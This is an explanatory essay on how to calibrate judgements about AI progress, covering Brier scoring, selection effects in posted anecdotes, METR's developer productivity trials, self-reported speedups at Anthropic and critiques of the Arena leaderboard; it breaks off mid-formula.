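# Why judgements about AI based on anecdote and community opinion are hard to calibrate, and which traits predict better ones

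## How judgements about AI can be scored, and why anecdotes cannot

Companies, governments and people choosing a career act on judgements about how capable present artificial intelligence (AI) systems are and how fast later ones will improve. Most of these judgements rest on the speaker's own use of a system, on stories that other users post, or on the mood among the people the speaker follows, and very few are ever checked. Forecasting research offers ways to check them, some of which began with meteorologists in the mid-twentieth century. These methods have fairly strict criteria for which judgements can turn out right or wrong.

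People who watch the same systems closely can reach very different conclusions. On 13 November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away. His evidence included a report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, which found that the AI company Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the previous year's rate. On the same day the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, wrote that generative AI was still unreliable and poor at following instructions, and that its finances were failing. He cited studies showing little return on investment, companies that rehired staff after boasting about AI, and falling share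 prices.

Marcus and Patel disagree less clearly than they seem to. Marcus writes mostly about money, and an AI company could go bankrupt in 2027 without making Patel's prediction false. Marcus also allows that some future AI may be better, but gives no date. Three days earlier, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly while organisations change slowly, which is compatible with much of both posts. To find out whether Marcus or Patel is right, one first has to find an event to which they would give different odds.

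### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is a statement about something people can later check, usually with a probability or a range attached. It resolves when its outcome is settled under rules written beforehand. We can learn very little about a forecaster from a single forecast. Someone who gave a 70% chance to an event that didn't happen was not exactly wrong, since the forecast included a 30% chance that it wouldn't.

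With many forecasts, we can measure two separate skills. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without telling people anything useful. A speaker on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, pointed out that it is easy to be well calibrated by giving everything a 50% chance. Strictly, the forecaster also has to toss a coin on each question to decide whether to phrase it as "this will happen" or "this will not", so that about half of the statements turn out to be true.

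The Brier score rewards both skills at once. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large, which matters when comparing older papers.

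Suppose a person says 90% on ten events and seven of them happen. Each of the seven adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the three misses adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten events, is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have got the same score. Saying 70% every time would have given a better score of 0.21, because each hit would have added 0.09 and each miss 0.49.

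There is a reason why 90% and 50% come out level. If a share q of the events happens, and the forecaster says p on every one, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The left-hand term measures miscalibration. Forecasts of 90% and 50% are both 20 points from the true share of 70%, so each adds 0.04 to the score. The right-hand term, here 0.21, remains for any forecaster who cannot tell the seven events that happen from the three that don't, and only better discrimination between them lowers it. A forecaster who gives five of the events 80%, of which four happen, and the other five 60%, of which three happen, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.20. If the forecaster instead gives five events 100%, all of which happen, and the other five 40%, of which two happen, the score falls to 0.12.

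The formula also shows why the score is hard to game. If a person believes the chance is q, their expected penalty is smallest when they report q, rather than a more or less confident number.

Ten events are too few to show that someone is overconfident, though. A perfectly calibrated person who gives each of ten events a 90% chance will see seven or fewer happen about 7% of the time. Superforecasters, the generalists whom forecasting tournaments singled out for their accuracy, had to be accurate across many questions. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. When the true probability q is near 50%, q(1 − q) is close to 0.25, and better calibration can't lower it.

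Both problems came up when Metaculus (2023), a website that combines the forecasts of thousands of users, reviewed its record on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and some critics had described its performance as near chance. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probabilities lie between 30% and 70%. It also ran a simulation in which the users' probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus was assessing its own performance, but the first point follows from arithmetic. The simulation implies, as Metaculus accepted, that 64 questions were too few to show whether the users were well or badly calibrated. A Brier score is therefore most informative when it compares people who answered the same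 questions.

To forecast a quantity, a forecaster gives a prediction interval, which is a range with a stated probability, such as 80%, of containing the true value. Forecasters can easily leave out the probability. For example, the forecaster Eli Lifland reported that METR, having estimated Anthropic's acceleration at about twofold, "would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x". That range is useful, but without a probability, a reader cannot tell how strongly a result of 3.5x would count against it.

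A group's interval forecasts can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answer. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers about 30 questions, half of which called for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. One asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* that the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. If the group had been calibrated, about nine in ten would have contained the true answer. Respondents were free to give wider ranges, even "0 to 100". They were volunteers from one website's readership with nothing at stake, so the exact size of the gap may not carry over to other groups. But Carlini found the same pattern across all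 the questions, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it was a fad.

### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

Carlini also noticed that confident people avoid claims that could be proved wrong. They will say that AI can never reason, but not that it will never beat a human at the board game Go. They will say that AI will be as smart as people with doctorates, but not that it will pass a particular university's qualifying exam. A claim needs a date, a measure, and a rule for settling it before it can be refuted, and it also needs a probability before it can be given a Brier score.

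The claim "this model is basically useless" can't be scored, because it doesn't specify the version of the model, the work, or the alternative it is being compared with. A version that could be scored might be "There is an 80% probability that, of 50 jobs drawn at random from this team's backlog in January 2027, the model will finish fewer than ten in a form that the usual reviewer accepts without changes." This is much narrower than what the speaker meant, because making a remark specific enough to score always loses some of its meaning.

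People disagree about how much is lost when a fuzzy idea is turned into a measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), one critic, Cindy Wu, objects that turning fuzzy ideas into measures nobody can game is most of the work of building general AI, and that Patel had skipped over it. Patel responds by suggesting measures such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Both can be measured, but a score on either would not show whether it captures what people mean by general intelligence.

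"AGI is close" can't be scored either. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, but definitions vary, and "close" might mean six months or ten years. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, lists some of the events people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the first effects in the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Because these events could be years apart, two people may give different dates while agreeing about when each event will happen, or may both say "2028" and mean different events.

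Some disagreements are better specified. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November 2026, features Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary, they differ mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. This disagreement has a date and two probabilities, but it is still imprecise. In the conversation, Erdil gives 10–20% for "the next three years", which runs to November 2029, almost a year past the summary's deadline. Nobody has named a judge to decide whether AI is "more competent than any human expert", either.

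Even if a judge settled the question, the result would be limited evidence about which of the two men is the better forecaster. Suppose Kokotajlo gives the explosion a 50% chance of coming in time and Erdil gives it 20%. If it comes in time, that outcome was 2.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's. If it doesn't, that outcome was 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view (80% against 50%). These numbers are called likelihood ratios, and neither is large. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *AI #194* that a forecaster whose expected date passes quietly should lose some credibility, but not nearly all of it, because events arrive later than a well-calibrated median half the time. Applying this argument to each miss separately would excuse a bad forecaster forever, so people should judge forecasters by their track record, meaning all their checkable past forecasts, including the misses.

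Khoja's forecast in *AI and Its Consequences* has nearly everything needed to score it. It gives an 85% chance that a leading AI system will score above 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the end of August 2026. The forecast's squared error will be about 0.02 if that happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. People could still disagree about whether a developer's own test run counts.

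Such quibbles, and neglect, delay the resolution of a fair number of questions. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some of the others were not yet due. Someone also has to apply the rule for settling a question, and *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* describes a less excusable delay. The person who had written many of the site's AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but had not done so eighteen months later.

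### How little a posted success proves

An anecdote is a report of one or a few experiences with AI, selected without a known sampling rule. Anecdotes are vivid and often true, but the problem is how they reach the reader.

Suppose one person thinks a new model can build a working computer game from a single prompt 5% of the time, and another thinks 60%. They agree on a prompt, run it once, and get a working game. That result was 12 times as likely on the second view as on the first. This one trial should move an onlooker who was undecided between the two views from 50% to about 92% confidence in the second.

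Now suppose that many people try, and that everyone who succeeds posts the result while the rest say nothing. The chance that an onlooker sees a success is then the chance that at least one person succeeds.

| People who try | Chance of at least one success if the rate is 5% | Chance of at least one success if the rate is 60% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| 10 | 40% | over 99.9% | 2.5 |
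| 30 | 79% | almost 100% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% | 1.01 |

When a hundred people have tried a model, a report that one of them succeeded is almost no evidence of how reliable it is, and popular models have millions of users. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be tried, reported or noticed. It can occur even when everyone is honest, and it can affect a single user too. Someone who makes 20 attempts with a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success.

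Posted failures are no better as evidence. If a single trial chosen in advance fails, the result favours the pessimist's view by 2.4 to 1, because the pessimist gave failure a 95% chance and the optimist gave it 40%. But if ten people try, at least one failure is over 99% likely even if the model succeeds 60% of the time, so a screenshot of a foolish answer would be expected on either view.

The number of successes people post about a model is useful evidence of its ability only if we know how many people tried. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in December 2025 social media filled up with whole games and apps that Anthropic's Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. A hundred such posts could come from 2,000 attempts with a 5% success rate or from 167 attempts with a 60% success rate. Social media feeds don't show the number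 of attempts, which tends to jump when people get excited about a model. A surge in posted successes is therefore rather good evidence that a model is popular but only weak evidence that it is better.

A person's long experience with AI includes failures as well as successes, but it is limited to the tasks their job involves. When Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a commenter named Jim asked whether he had a real job where he used AI every day, because Jim did, and "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel agreed that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but said his prediction depended on AI research, where machines can check many of the results. Jim's observation may therefore be perfectly accurate and still provide little evidence about Patel's prediction. People also remember their experience selectively, and work can feel faster or slower than it is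 when timed.

### What anecdotes are good for, and what can replace them

A single verified case is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot do something at all, however many attempts came before it. Patel gives several examples from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 one reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. A case like this doesn't show how often AI succeeds, what it costs, or which neighbouring abilities come with it. For example, Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful new mathematical questions. A posted failure can refute a claim in the same way, since one deleted database is enough to disprove that a system never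 deletes databases.

Anecdotes also suggest what to measure. Users had long complained that AI handles messy, open-ended work badly. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by having AI agents conduct open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Wiblin describes others who put AI managers in charge of simulated vending machines, and then of a real café and shop.

The usual alternative to anecdotes is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems. Every system faces the same tasks and its failures count towards the score, which removes the selection bias in a feed of success stories. But the choice of tasks is still selective, because tasks with answers that a machine can check are much easier to turn into benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how AI performs on those tasks and how it performs on open-ended work. Pooling many benchmarks,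 as the research group Epoch AI does with 40 of them in its Capabilities Index, reduces the effect of any single test's quirks but still leaves out the kinds of work that no test covers.

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long they take a person. A model's horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a stated success rate, 50% or 80%. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had no standard tasks long enough to challenge them. Wiblin finds the progress impressive but advises caution, because the tasks are cleanly specified software work, which may be what AI does best, and software is only part of AI research. The human times also come from people who were new to the code, and someone who knew it well might need a tenth as long.

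According to METR's rule of thumb, on tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Two honest people with different jobs can therefore use the same model all year, and one will find that it always works while the other finds that it never does.

A series of such measurements can be used for trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by continuing the past rate of change. The result depends heavily on which period's rate is continued. Time horizons doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months after that. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by 64. In Wiblin's deliberately absurd example, Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its early 2026 rate and equals the whole world's economic output in early 2028. Growth will obviously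 slow before then, but the trend does not show when. Still, an extrapolation takes very little effort to make and gives a date and a number. It is therefore a fair baseline that human judges of AI must beat to add anything, much as a constant 50% is for yes-or-no questions.

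## Software developers who thought AI had sped them up

Even people who use AI at work every day can't see how long the same job would have taken without it. METR measured AI's effect on task time in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 software developers who took part thought AI had cut their task time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

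### The 2025 trial

The participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code is public and whose contributors review each other's changes. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any they expected to take more than two hours.

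The developers then estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it, before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They typically recorded their screens, sent the finished work to another developer for review, made the changes the reviewer wanted, and reported how long it had all taken. METR paid them $150 an hour. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

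Because the tasks were listed before they were randomly assigned, AI could not change what counted as a task. Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or changes submitted, and both can rise without anyone getting more done. AI may write ten lines where a person would write five, or a developer may submit one job in three pieces.

The table shows what each group's average answer implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

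| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the true slowdown could have been small, but all four guesses are well outside the interval. The measured figure is adjusted for task difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance estimates.

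The economists and machine-learning experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. They still did worse than the developers, and the machine-learning experts did not do visibly better than the economists. Because payments could not fall below zero, an honest forecast did not always pay best. That flaw does little to explain why both groups' average forecasts were so inaccurate, predicting a speedup when AI had slowed the developers down.

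The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long and which would be short. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, probably because developers find out how long each task took when they finish it, but almost never do the same task both with and without AI.

### Why they were slower, and why they didn't notice

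Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five of them. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and it slowed them down more on tasks where they rated themselves expert. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. It lacked the unwritten knowledge that contributors build up over years, such as which odd-looking line is there to support an old version. Finally, using AI was optional even when it was allowed, so over-optimism probably led developers to keep using it where it slowed them down.

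The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. Splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it, which is evidence against inexperience as the cause. Some developers said that taking part in a study had led them to use AI more than was sensible, but the data do not show how much this mattered.

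None of this explains why the developers failed to notice. Nate Rush, who helped lead the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial did not fully address that question. A possible answer comes from the account of one participant, Domenic Denicola, who has maintained jsdom, a project that imitates most of a web browser, since 2012. He did 19 tasks for the trial over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. He had expected one of those nine to take 30 minutes, but it took more than four hours. Another, writing a large batch of tests, took over four hours instead of one.

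He first thought the coin toss had been unlucky. But he had misjudged tasks in both directions, with and without AI, and he decided to trust the statistics over his own second-guessing. In his notes he found a lot of wasted time. The AI didn't follow the project's style despite many examples in neighbouring folders, and it got stuck in loops on jobs as simple as putting filenames in alphabetical order. At one point a Google model kept adding a constant that isn't in the official web standard, even after he objected. On the tasks without AI, he had just written code he knew how to write.

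AI had changed how the work felt to him. Getting it to produce dozens of similar tests with as little help as possible was a kind of game, and more fun than typing them out. "But I don't think it was faster," he wrote. If people judge speed partly by how tedious a job feels, a tool that removes tedium will seem to save time even when it slows them down. This is a guess based on one person's experience, although other developers in the trial also said working with AI took less effort.

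The slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools, used by experts on large projects they knew well. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for giving whole coding jobs to an AI agent, had appeared as a preview only weeks before Denicola started. He worked with one AI at a time and thought the real gains would come from running many in parallel, which the trial did not test. Becker and colleagues warned that better systems might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. The 19% figure is therefore almost no guide to what AI does for a programmer in December 2026. The finding about self-assessment depends less on the particular tool, because it concerns what people can perceive.

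### A second trial that lost its comparison group

In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger. They worked on more than 800 tasks under much the same rules. When they could use AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

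Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But METR called the data unreliable mainly because a growing share of developers were so attached to AI that they refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

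A few missing tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. With AI, the whole list takes 16 hours instead of 20, a saving of 20%. If the developer doesn't submit the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Randomisation can't fix this, because it only makes the comparison fair among the tasks that people submit.

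Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others did something unrelated while an AI agent worked, which made it hard to tell how long the agent's task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates of the speedup were probably too low, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how large the speedup was.

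In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, roughly estimated how much the missing tasks and developers affected the result. The time saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. So developers had some idea in advance of where AI would help. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD picked the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and no reanalysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted. Still, fairly ordinary assumptions about the missing tasks can triple the estimate.

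In spring 2025, these developers relied on first-hand experience and misjudged both the size and the direction of AI's effect. A year later, anyone still quoting the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools was probably wrong about the direction too, even though the figure came from the best experiment available. An experiment takes months to run and publish, and the tools it tested go out of date in that time. Repeating it also gets harder as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

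### Working faster and producing more of value

Asking people how much AI speeds them up is much easier than timing them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI. When three differently worded questions asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

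People can give both answers honestly, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours changing code, with each document or code change taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still divides the day equally, they produce four documents and eight code changes.

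There are two ways to calculate the speedup. The old day's work used to take eight hours and would now take six, which makes the engineer 1.33 times as fast. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, which makes the engineer 1.5 times as fast. The gain in value is between the two. The first figure leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has made quicker. The second counts the extra code changes at the hours they would have taken without AI, although the engineer hadn't thought them worth that much time.

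The gap widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the two speed figures become 1.67 and 3. Suppose we measure value as the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. A developer in this position could then truthfully report being three times as fast while producing about 2.2 times as much value.

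METR's staff call a job that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, an academic might spend four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by how long the week's tasks would have taken without AI, the academic is 3.9 times as fast, even if hardly anyone visits the website.

This assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know, and METR accepts that such mistakes can push the value of someone's work outside the range between the two speed figures. The trials also timed tasks that developers had already chosen, so they could miss useful work that nobody would have attempted without AI.

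The survey's numbers are hard to check. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. Respondents also thought that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the first trial, which found a slowdown. The two results concern different people and different quantities, so they could both be right. The 1.3 closely matches what people said about themselves at the time, which shows that self-reports are consistent from one year to the next, but they could be wrong in the same way each time.

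METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had produced public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described achievements that didn't fit what METR understood AI agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, although "faster" or "more" described it better than "more valuable". The remaining two had given too little information to judge. These were the most extreme answers in the survey, where one would expect the most exaggeration, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a typical answer such as 1.5 is.

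METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They may have known about the 2025 trial and made their answers more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do different work from other respondents, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that learning about a measured bias helps people correct for it. But nobody timed METR's staff, so the survey can't show whether their answers were more accurate or only lower.

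### Self-reports and measurements at Anthropic

The largest claims in 2026 came from inside an AI company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as before. It added that this figure almost certainly overstated the true gain, because it didn't account for the quality of the code.

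In July Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much writing eight times as much code might raise researchers' total output. If they used to spend half their time on code, and the rest of their work stays the same, a standard economic model gives a gain of the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The gain is well below eight because extra code adds less without extra ideas and experiments to go with it. It is smaller still if AI writes wordier code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83, and assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code the most, Kwa got a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's overall guess was around 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagreed.

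Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in March 2026, when their median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having all its employees work four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey to argue that its model was not close to automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

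By October, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model were reporting in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was then finishing an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. The study produced the twofold estimate that Patel relied on, which compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

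The two numbers conflict less than they seem to, because AI research also depends on computing power. By one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, the pace of progress rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. Doubling the pace would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive, while a real twelvefold gain in productivity would make progress 3.9 times as fast. That is more than the threefold acceleration that METR said would not surprise it. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, but it suggests that the polls' estimates were too high.

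Some outsiders had instead underestimated the speedup from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration.

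METR's estimate rests on more than polls. It also draws on the scores of unreleased models on a fixed index of benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index also favours tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole.

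METR has since run a pilot experiment in which nobody had to give up AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Each participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Since every participant worked on the same task, nobody could hold back the jobs where AI helps most. But the result compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. It also comes from a single task that the researchers chose, whereas the developers in the 2025 trial worked on their own tasks.

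## Online verdicts on new models and shifts in community mood

A controlled experiment on AI takes months, but people form opinions of a new model within days of its release. They try a few prompts, post the results and read what others have posted. The software engineer Sean Goedecke recalls in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the early consensus was that it wasn't a strong model. Three months later, a version of it called GPT-5-Codex was his preferred model for coding jobs that an AI agent does largely by itself.

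### Testing a model with a few favourite prompts

Many people try the same few prompts on every new model. The programmer Simon Willison asks for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and others use word puzzles that earlier models got wrong.

Luck has a large effect on a test of only a few prompts. Suppose one model succeeds on 60% of the prompts a person might ask and another succeeds on 75%. If the person gives both models five prompts, the weaker one ties with the stronger in 23.3% of comparisons and beats it in 19.4%, so it does at least as well about 43% of the time. This falls to about 7% with 50 prompts and about 1% with 100, but hardly anyone runs 100 prompts on launch day.

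The choice of prompts also causes problems. Goedecke points out that some strong models fail particular trick questions for no obvious reason, and that puzzles become less informative as they are made trickier to keep up with better models. Two drawings are easy to compare at a glance unless both are fairly good. If one model draws a pelican on a bicycle with its feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it's hard to say which drawing is better.

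Goedecke also suggests why progress might seem to stop when it hasn't. He would lose at chess to a program from the early 1980s, so judging only by his own games, he would think chess programs had stopped improving around then, though they have improved enormously since. A person can see a model improve until it is about as good as they are at the task, and after that each new version looks much the same. This could explain some reports of a plateau, but a real plateau would look the same to that person, so the argument can't show that progress is continuing.

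People with different jobs may also honestly disagree about which model is best. In GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of models on realistic tasks from many occupations, ChatGPT was better at a sales manager's work and Claude at a financial adviser's.

Informal testing can still be useful if people do it carefully. In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, management professor Ethan Mollick argues that standard benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so people who want help with writing or business advice have little besides informal testing to rely on. He thinks that with enough practice, a person can notice real differences between models that are hard to put into words. Goedecke is less sure, because people could very easily fool themselves.

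For decisions that matter, Mollick recommends testing models on the work they will do, running each test several times and having experts grade the results. He asked several models to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10, and repeated the question ten times with each model. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but some models rated the idea several points higher than others, and Mollick would have given it 2 at most. Asking each model only once would not have shown whether these differences were lasting or due to chance.

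GDPval is his example of how to do this thoroughly. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks that took people four to seven hours. Other experts then spent over an hour per question grading the answers, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The best models beat the professionals at software development, but pharmacists and industrial engineers easily beat the models. Those results were out of date within a year. According to Wiblin, by July 2026 graders preferred the human answer to the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, although by then the graders were AI systems.

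### Letting a crowd vote

Pooling many people's comparisons also reduces the effect of luck. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, described the site as the go-to place for judging models by feel and said that billions of dollars of investment partly depended on its scores.

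In April 2025 researchers from several universities and companies published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of the site. According to a summary by the AI company Cohere, some of whose researchers took part, they analysed 2 million comparisons of 243 models. They found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model, 27 in one case, and published only the best score. Even if all 27 were equally good, some would score higher by luck, so the best score would probably be too high.

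Arena replied in *Our response* that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, a policy it had published in March 2024. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. The critics had suggested a gain of more than 100 points, which Arena attributed to a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

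If Arena's calculation is right, private testing could reorder nearly tied models but could not make a poor model look excellent. Arena did agree to label some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Visitors also often can't tell whether an answer is correct and may vote for the better-written one instead, a problem that more votes can't fix.

### Why a thousand opinions can count as five

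Arena's voters don't know which model they are judging, but people on social media usually know the model's name and have read other opinions before they post their own. They are therefore likely to make similar mistakes, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence that they are right.

If n people's errors each have the same variance, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent people:

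n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

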